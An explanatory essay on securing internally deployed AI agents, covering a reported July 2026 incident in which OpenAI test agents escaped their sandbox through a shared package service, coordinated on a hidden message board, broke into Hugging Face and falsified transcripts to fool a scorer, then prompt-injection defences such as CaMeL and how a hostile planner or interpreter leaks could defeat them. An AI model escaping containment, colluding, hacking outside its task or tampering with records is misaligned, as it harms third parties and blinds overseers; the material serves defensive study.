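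In a comment on the essay *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, a reader points out that a company can dismiss one bad developer out of 100 and lose only 1% of its staff, whereas any measure against one copy of a model affects all 100 copies. However, retraining the model can also correct all 100 copies at once.

An AI agent can do a lot before anyone reads the log, so monitoring that only reports afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. Companies deliberately slow people down by requiring a colleague's approval for dangerous actions. An operator has more direct control over an agent than an employer has over staff, because the host software runs every tool call. The operator can make the agent wait for approval, limit its rate of actions or stop it altogether, but these controls take away some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

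### Keeping the model an outsider

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* explains that companies protect themselves from their users and from their staff in very different ways. Users are outsiders, and the software should restrict them without an employee having to review what they try. For example, nothing a user types into a new Facebook post should ever make the software show them a stranger's private messages. Engineers are insiders who need broad access, so companies have other people check their work through code review and require several engineers to approve a sensitive command. These checks are expensive but manageable, because a company has far fewer engineers than users and can dismiss or report anyone it catches.

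According to the essay, security staff at AI companies often think of their future AI workers as outsiders who will use small, carefully restricted interfaces. Its author expects this approach to fail because AIs will need broad access to do an engineer's work. They would then have the access of insiders while being as numerous as outside users, which combines the difficulties of securing a system against each group. The author is unsure about this point, though most of the argument depends on it.

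A reader with a background in enterprise IT defends the outsider approach by suggesting a hard boundary between the machines that run the model and the tools the model may use. Running on a machine does not give a model access to it, just as a document does not gain access to the computer that displays it. The company can put the weights, monitoring system and logs on one side of the boundary and the agent's tools on the other. Any sign that the agent has affected the first side then calls for an investigation, as it would with an outside user. Large companies already separate duties this way when they deny their administrators access to the systems that record what the administrators do.

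Other readers add that an AI needs less standing access than a person. An employee would resign if she had to request permission a thousand times a day for single rows of a database, but an agent can do this, and software can grant the routine requests. The main counter-argument is that companies will be tempted to give agents broad access because such agents are cheaper to build and probably work better. One reply is that human developers would also be faster with full control of the production servers, but most companies refuse to give it to them.

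The boundary can make the agent that is fixing issue 212 an outsider to the machines that run its model, which would stop it from copying its weights or deleting the logs. But the agent must still be able to change the project's code, so it is an insider with respect to that code and its work needs review. An AI company has a harder problem, because the code its agents work on may include the software that trains and runs the models. The research agent in the sabotage scenario had been asked to help with such software, so a boundary that kept it away from the training system would also have kept it from doing its job.

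## The July 2026 break-out of OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got through a hard boundary meant to keep them off the open internet and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No outsider directed them. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, about a month after Hugging Face released its own timeline. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

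### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. In each task, the agent is given a vulnerability in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a flag that proves the attack worked. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the given vulnerability.

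About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the system prompts OpenAI uses in its products and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, so it was left to the test environment to contain them.

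Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine, with no direct internet connection. To install software, agents used a package service, OpenAI's self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from public sources. Many workloads shared a single credential for this service. Some agents could also read web pages through another service, WebCache.

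### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files, failed, and left a file of its own behind. On 12 May another agent deliberately left a note there, asking any agent that had a certain missing file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added more. Because of the shared credential, none of this required hacking. By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

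People at OpenAI noticed something on three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, although agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before.
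- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the service out, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at this point about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had identified the board eight days before the second alert, but that information evidently hadn't reached the leaders.

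The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents had used it to open a public website.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. On 8 July, some of them discovered they could create folders in the package service's cache and began writing messages as folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined. They set up mailboxes, assigned one another work, and started signing messages cryptographically after one agent impersonated another by mistake.

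On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them (simulated computers running on real ones). The second agent then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal internal files, including the company's own credentials. By that afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator access in several parts of its infrastructure. In total they ran code on 41 production workers, which are programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face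 Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Around 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Many of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

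### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned attacks on its own research systems. Agents from another unreleased model had found key material that earlier agents had left in the package cache and used it to make themselves administrators. Agents also took over a cluster of machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

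On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

### The package service in the trusted computing base

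The test environment depended on several assumptions, and they did not all fail.

| What the design relied on | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A container keeps an agent's code away from the rest of the machine | Two agents took over the surrounding virtual machines |
| Network controls refuse direct internet connections | They refused one on 9 July |
| The package service contacts the internet only to fetch software | Agents made it contact other addresses |
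| Agents in separate containers cannot communicate | About 1,200 did, through the package service |
| Somebody stops a run when an alert reveals serious trouble | On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June |

The security policy was that the agents must not reach the open internet. OpenAI says the package service was meant to let agents install packages while reducing direct outside access and making the system more reliable. The service accepted requests from the agents and could reach the internet itself. If an agent could make it fetch something other than a package, the policy failed even if every container worked correctly. The service was therefore part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

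It was a poor candidate for that position. It was not tamper-proof, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, because agents gained administrator rights over it in June and again on 13 July. It was also too large to analyse completely, since it was a commercial product that handled several package formats, ran plugins and stored files. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that the release notes for one later version list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A product like this can still work well for serving packages to a company's own programmers, who have no reason to attack it.

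### What an inventory would have caught

Neither of the earlier inventories for the coding agent would have exposed the problem. If the model is trusted, packages are an entry point because a publisher might put something harmful in them, and an internal package service is a defence against that. If the model is untrusted, the inventory lists package installation, but the suggested limit is a fixed list of packages. That list controls only what the service should hand over, not what else a request might make the service do.

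The analyst would have had to treat the package service as a separate system and the agents as U, the adversary in Manadhata and Wing's model.

| Part of the package service | Would an inventory reveal the danger? |
| --- | --- |
| Package requests and the fetches they cause | Yes: an entry point for agents leads to an exit point on the internet |
| Cached files and folder names | Yes: these are untrusted data items that every agent can read and many can write |
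| Login and administration interfaces | Yes: agents can reach them and try to get in |
| Unknown flaws in those interfaces | No: the method counts interfaces, not bugs |
| Messages between agents | Not in the standard model, which has only one adversary |

The last row shows a limitation of the formal model, which would treat a thousand agents in a thousand containers as the same U. A message from one agent to another would stay within U and so break no rule. To identify the board as a security failure, the analyst needs a separate adversary for each container and a policy that forbids data from passing between containers.

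An inventory of OpenAI's systems would also have omitted the Hugging Face credentials, because they were in a public dataset that belonged to neither the agents nor OpenAI.

### Could any containment have held?

Christodorescu and colleagues, who argue that the model belongs outside the TCB, identify three failures behind the incident in the revised version of their paper. Blocking direct connections did not achieve complete mediation, because the package service would make outbound requests for the agents. The service's shared, writable storage broke information-flow control by connecting containers that should have been isolated. Agents also used access meant for fetching packages to reach arbitrary sites, which violated least privilege.

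This fits the facts, but with hindsight almost any break-in can be described as a failure of one of these principles. A better test is what they would have required beforehand. Complete mediation would have required a separate firewall behind the package service that let it contact only approved package sources. That should have blocked the website that agents reached on 8 July, even with the service's flaws unrepaired. Information-flow control would have required separate storage for each run.

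Least privilege is hard to apply here because, according to Wijk and colleagues, agents could create their message folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The researchers' understanding is that the product isn't explicitly designed to stop users from communicating through it. A narrower credential would not have been enough, so OpenAI would have needed a different service or a separate copy for each agent.

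Christodorescu and colleagues also consider the objection that no containment will hold as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The incident lends some support to this objection. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in June, got around the repairs within two days in July, exploited another unknown flaw on 13 July, and adapted a published attack on the Linux kernel on 19 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

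Running more agents also makes an escape more likely. If 20,000 agents each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 (an invented figure) of finding a way out, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 86%. If the agents share a message board, one that succeeds can tell the others how. Keeping runs apart therefore limits the damage from a flaw, even when it doesn't stop agents from finding the flaw.

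Christodorescu and colleagues reply that these failures don't mean containment is inherently ineffective. They call for protections that cover the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes. Removing permissions from an explicit policy also leaves everything it already excluded still excluded, a guarantee that retraining a model doesn't provide. But this holds only if the software enforces the policy correctly. OpenAI narrowed the permitted requests when it rebuilt the package service, but the agents still got out through other weaknesses.

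The two sides mainly disagree about whether an agent's chance of finding a way out can be zero. That is unrealistic for a large general-purpose product, but it may be achievable for a small component with a machine-checked proof, like the seL4 kernel, at least for the kinds of flaw the proof covers. The incident is strong evidence against relying on large shared services. It provides little evidence about how OpenAI's agents would have done against a small, purpose-built gateway, because they never faced a boundary of that sort.

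The one piece of evidence on the other side is thin. The network controls refused a direct connection on 9 July, but the agent went around them. Ten days later, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's cloud environment created new connections open to the internet, so the network boundary depended on how well its settings were protected.

### What the agents were after

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's inference that the agents expected to find ExploitGym's models, datasets and reference solutions on Hugging Face. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online.

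Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Most of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the computed flags.

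The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

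Impossible tasks clearly played a part. The 198 tasks no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was over forty times as likely to come up there as any other task. Time may explain some of this difference, since agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Removing impossible tasks from the benchmark would help, but they also occur by accident, as with the spreadsheet in May.

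The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to join in. Another stopped a fellow agent from emailing a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, although the email would have been sent from a machine the agents had already hacked. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

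For agents that arrived late, the board worked rather like a prompt injection, because they read text from another party and changed what they were doing. For a quarter of the 100 agents, a direct assignment was among the apparent reasons for joining. A filter on messages between agents might have kept many of these recruits out of the attack. It would not have stopped the first agents, who looked for a way to cheat before anyone had written to them.

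### Tampering with the record

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they developed ways to falsify them. They could break out of their containers and replace part of the software that executed their tool calls, so that the transcript listed one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Every case they saw was a small test, though more extensive tampering would have been harder to spot.

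OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use some other record. The discrepancy matters for any defence that relies on logs, because if software within an agent's reach writes the log, that software is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

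The investigation itself relied on a model that may be misaligned. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the perspective of the agents it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI also chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from what they published. The researchers say no important information is missing except where they note it.

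### Security and alignment failed together

OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security. It reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had earned rewards for getting around their tasks. One was supposed to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It broke into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received full credit. Another had to set the time on a social media post but had no button for it, so it gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. Such probing became more common during one training run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant in that run, but serious forms of it, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

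The research model had also trained during the weeks when the package service offered a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI thinks that rewards for using improvised channels in training probably made using the board a more obvious idea in July. If so, the gap in the sandbox helped create the tendency that later led agents to exploit it. This is a reason to contain agents well during training even when they can do no immediate harm, because training reinforces whatever they did on the way to a reward.

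Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this explanation. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. METR's records give some reason to doubt that misbehaviour is that rare. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results.

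OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope infrastructure. As a rough estimate, that would have reduced the number of attacking agents in July from 700 to seven. But it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials and one to devise the malicious dataset. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the prompt's wording, because the ExploitGym instructions already told agents to use only the named vulnerability. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

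### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research containers off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It also moved all the containers' workloads into virtual machines, initially with no outbound network access. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term changes include two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, controls to stop those workloads from altering their own network boundaries, and regular attacks by its own models to find gaps. OpenAI is also adding training rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour, and monitoring of agents' written reasoning during training and evaluation.

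OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew the details of the incident. The agents were also easy to monitor because they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although they put a lot of effort into falsifying their actions. Future models might disguise their reasoning better.

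Another alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they let the run continue after confirming that agents were misusing the package service. OpenAI has therefore also changed the rule for responders. If the teams on call can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet-access service when their work requires it. On 26 May, agents used WebCache, a service with a similar purpose, to write files to Hugging Face and set up a relay to the rest of the web. A service that only returns stored pages would be much safer, but it would still be a shared service between untrusted agents and the internet, so OpenAI has to count it as part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

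## CaMeL, an agent design that checks the model's plan

A sandbox limits which machines and files an agent can reach, but it doesn't check what passes through a permitted channel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a prompt injection can still make an agent that is allowed to send email leak confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") checks each action against the origin of the data in it. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. They built on Simon Willison's proposal to use two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads anything an outsider may have written.

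### One request, step by step

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Willison (2025) discusses this example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

One model, the planner, receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

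```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, text="Here is the document.", attachment=file)
```

`ask_reader` calls the other model, the reader. The reader has to read the notes, which anyone at the meeting could have edited, but it has no tools and can only return a value.

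An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `address` carries the label of the notes. Each call to the reader receives only the values named in that line. This keeps the labels specific, so one web page does not taint everything the agent writes afterwards.

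Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. A reasonable one for email attachments is

allow send_email(to, attachment) if to ∈ readers(attachment)

where readers(attachment) is the set of people with whom the user has already shared the file. In any other case the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose somebody has added a false address for Bob to the notes. The reader returns that address, and Willison's original design would have sent the file there. CaMeL's interpreter stops because the address is not among those allowed to read the file. If the added line instead told the agent to delete the user's files, nothing would happen, because the reader cannot delete anything and the program has no step that deletes files. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection against added actions *control-flow integrity*. Outside data may determine which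 of the planner's branches runs, but it cannot add a new one.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such designs, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, and 35 goals for planted prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues report in their revised abstract that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

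Other groups have measured lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing design, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and on, using two models. It also cites a test on the Slack tasks by the developers of TypeGuard, a similar system.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks | Completed when nobody attacked |
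| --- | --- | --- |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | all 97 | 77% |
| *SecureClaw* | all 97 | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 16 in banking | 67% and 71% |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 16 in banking | 37.5% with both models |
| TypeGuard's developers, policies on | 21 in Slack | 33% |

Some of the spread probably comes from the set-up. The planner has to write code to parse a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so it needs a description of the format. AgentDojo's tools do not come with one, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions to get reasonable results.

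The policies do seem to reduce the number of tasks completed, although 16 tasks are too few to measure the effect well. The 95% interval around 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%. TypeGuard also completed fewer tasks with its policies, finishing 8 of the 21 Slack tasks with them and 15 without. Its developers observe that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill that is in a file, so the payment details have to come from a source the policy does not trust.

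CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw*'s test succeeded. In Garby and colleagues' completed runs, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. So as long as the planner was honest, the policies stopped very few attacks that separating the two models had not already stopped. These are also fixed sets of attacks, and the newest models may resist them without help. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark without CaMeL.

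### Two successors from 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied teams in which one agent hands subtasks to others. They put CaMeL on each agent, set no policies, and found that an attacker could still get the team to do what they wanted, even though each agent kept to its own planner's program. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of some job applications to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the database, which contains a planted instruction. The coordinating agent pastes the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent, whose planner treats the whole request as coming from its user. That planner writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to an outsider.

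Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries values that do depend on a tool's output, which the receiving planner cannot read. Averaged over five models, attacks in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

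*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. The paper's headline figure, up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, allows the agent five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed without the protection.

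An attacker can also choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent followed its own plan for dismissing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. Policies help little here because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

### An honest planner as an assumption

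In all of these tests, the attacker controlled data and the planner tried to serve the user. Foerster and colleagues state that their attacker cannot access or modify the planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity as confinement to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. This definition assumes that the planner faithfully turns the instruction into a program.

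This is reasonable against outsiders, because the planner reads nothing they wrote. But a backdoor or a harmful disposition is in the planner's weights before it reads anything. Christodorescu and colleagues set a stricter standard in the revised version of their paper. They neither assume nor rule out misalignment, reward hacking and backdoors, and want the security argument to hold whatever the model is like. One can test CaMeL against that standard by treating the planner as the adversary and leaving the rest of the design unchanged.

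### The same request with a hostile planner

The user again asks the agent to send Bob his document. The policy still allows an attachment to go only to people who may read the file.

| What the hostile planner writes | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Fetch the payroll file and email it to a stranger | stopped, because the stranger is not among the file's readers |
| Send Bob an old draft with the wrong prices, which he may also read | passes |
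| Change the message to "We are cancelling the contract" | passes |
| Delete the document after sending it | passes, unless another policy covers deletion |
| Carry out whatever instructions the notes contain | passes, but every resulting tool call still meets the policy |

The interpreter still blocks flows that the policy forbids, because it applies the policy to the labels regardless of who wrote the program or why. Control-flow integrity, however, no longer protects the user. The agent still keeps to the program, but the misaligned model has written the attack into it.

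An honest planner can also undermine the protection. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that the planner had written a loop with a case for each tool, which let the file's author choose the agent's actions. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded this way.

Some policies also protect better than others against a hostile planner. Willison describes a simpler rule for email: the agent may send a message only if the recipient's address is trusted. That works when a false address can come only from the notes. But a hostile planner can write a stranger's address directly into the program, and an interpreter that treats the planner's text as if it came from the user will accept the address. Similarly, in multi-CaMeL, an instruction to another agent counts as trusted if it does not depend on any tool's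 output, so a hostile coordinating planner could direct the whole team. A rule about who may read a file does not have this weakness, because the list of readers comes from the file store, not the planner.

A hostile planner also makes CaMeL's policies more important than its separation of the models. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that an honest planner would never include in the program for that task, so separating the models was generally enough. A hostile planner can put any action into its program, so only the policies can stop it, and they roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, so their attack rate of zero is not evidence about a hostile planner.

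### Leaks through the interpreter

Forbidden flows stay forbidden only if the labels are right, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One of them is a version of a puzzle that computer scientists have known for decades. The following program tells a stranger whether a secret bank balance exceeds 10,000:

```
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
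if rich: send_email(to=stranger, text="rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line runs and the interpreter marks `low` as secret. The fourth line's condition is then false, so the interpreter skips the assignment to `rich` and never marks `rich` as secret. The last line therefore appears to depend only on public data, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so either way the stranger learns whether the balance is high.

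Another gap is that the loop that retries a failed program runs outside the tracked part of the system. Secret data can determine whether the policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about that data. Twenty answers are enough to identify one value among a million.

An outsider who controls only the data would find it hard to get such a program written, but a hostile planner can write it directly. Gaps that seem minor under the original threat model therefore become serious. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing the restricted Python with a small security-oriented language, because features such as exceptions make it hard to determine where information can flow.

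Garby and colleagues went further and designed a language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that secret or untrusted inputs cannot influence outputs whose labels exclude them. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model generates, so it does not depend on the planner's honesty. The only leak it permits is what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

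### A trusted computing base without a language model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, leave language models out of the trusted computing base (TCB) altogether. In their design, called Trinity, a model proposes actions from a fixed list, and conventional software decides whether to carry them out. The TCB has five parts:

1. a parser that reads the proposed action
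2. an engine that evaluates the authorisation policy
3. a component that labels data and checks where it may flow
4. adapters that turn an approved action into a real tool call
5. a log to which the system can add entries but not change them

The decision is a function with a fixed answer for each input:

σ(action, parameters, context) ∈ {allow, deny}

Bhattarai and Vu's main theorem is that if σ works correctly and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies. Their threat model mentions only adversaries who plant content for the agent to read, but the theorem covers all outputs, whatever caused them, so it also applies to a misaligned model.

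Unlike CaMeL's planner, Trinity's reads untrusted documents itself. Bhattarai and Vu expect that an attacker may take it over completely, so they do not promise control-flow integrity. Replacing an honest planner with a hostile one would break one of CaMeL's guarantees but none of Trinity's, only because Trinity offers fewer. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design does not stop a user who is allowed to send emails from sending harmful ones.

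In the paper's example, an email may contain confidential material only after an action called DECLASSIFY, which the model can itself choose. If σ approves that action whenever the model proposes it, a hostile model can declassify the payroll file and then send it. The guarantee therefore depends on having a person or a strict rule decide whether to approve DECLASSIFY.

Trinity is still a proposal. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for it, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and less than a 10% loss in task success, but they report no measurements. The task-success target is ambitious, because CaMeL completed about 45% fewer banking tasks when Garby and colleagues turned on its policies.

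The log cannot stop a permitted but harmful action, but it can help people discover one. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) builds a trusted computing base (TCB) mainly around such a log and treats the agent as the primary threat. Outsiders can check that nobody has altered an entry, as long as no adversary gains administrator rights on the computer. OpenAI's test agents gained such rights on several machines in July 2026.

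### The gap between the policy and the request

Bhattarai and Vu's list includes the engine that evaluates the policy but not the policy itself. Christodorescu and colleagues do count the policy as part of the TCB, and the old draft with the wrong prices shows why. Every component worked, and the harm came from what the rule allowed. If *Permitted* is the set of programs that the policy lets through and *Intended* is the set that the user would accept, there are two ways for the policy to be wrong:

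room for harm = *Permitted* − *Intended*

work refused = *Intended* − *Permitted*

A hostile planner can choose anything in the first set, and the second includes the banking tasks that CaMeL could no longer complete. Tightening a general rule shrinks the first set but usually enlarges the second, so the policy has to fit the task. A phone app's developer can write its policy once, but an agent's task changes with each request, as in the issue 745 example. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that someone or something must predict the right permissions from the user's words.

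A tight policy for the request about Bob would allow one search of the notes, one document and one email to the address that the user's contacts list gives for him. This rules out emailing the stranger and the deletion. It does not rule out sending the old draft, because a rule could only identify the document Bob asked for by reading and understanding the notes.

Users could write these policies themselves, but Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's main limitations. People would have to specify and maintain the rules, and frequent requests for approval would make them less watchful, as happened to Anthropic's testers. Willison says he finds such policies hard to think through even after two decades working on application security.

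The user might instead approve the planner's program before it runs. A five-line program is easy to check, but according to Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average 52 lines, and their own programs for operating a computer average 213 lines with about 40 branches. Roughly half of each of these longer programs is fallback code that does not run on a given occasion. A hostile planner could put the harmful step in one of these fallbacks, where it would look like error handling.

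### Policies written by a model

The remaining option is to have a model translate the request into a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues find that existing systems usually do this with a single call to a model and do not validate the result. They propose a criterion for a correct translation. If N is what the natural-language request permits and P is what the formal policy permits, then for every action *a* and every state *s* the system can reach,

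N permits *a* in *s* ⇔ P permits *a* in *s*

Nobody can check this directly, because N is ambiguous and any automated judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore describe three open problems: defining words such as "sensitive" for a particular system, finding restricted kinds of request and policy for which the check is reliable, and bounding how far a translated policy can stray from the request.

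Until these problems are solved, a model that writes the policy is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and it brings the same uncertainty as any other model there. If it is also the planner, the same disposition could lead it to write both a harmful program and a policy that allows it. A different model could write the policy from the request alone, before the system reads any outside data, and the policy would be short enough for a person to inspect, but the system would still rely on that model.

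Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, already gives its planner a limited power of this kind. The planner can *endorse* untrusted data, marking it as trustworthy for a certain use, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. With one model, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

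Randori's planner chooses its endorsements before it sees any outside data, so an attacker cannot use that data to influence them. A hostile planner could still endorse anything, so the planner is in the trusted computing base (TCB) for every rule about whether data is trustworthy. It is outside the TCB for rules about secrecy, because Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement weakens only the protections for trustworthiness, so the planner cannot use it to release a secret.

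A designer can limit a policy-writing model in a similar way, by letting it narrow a policy that people have written but never widen it:

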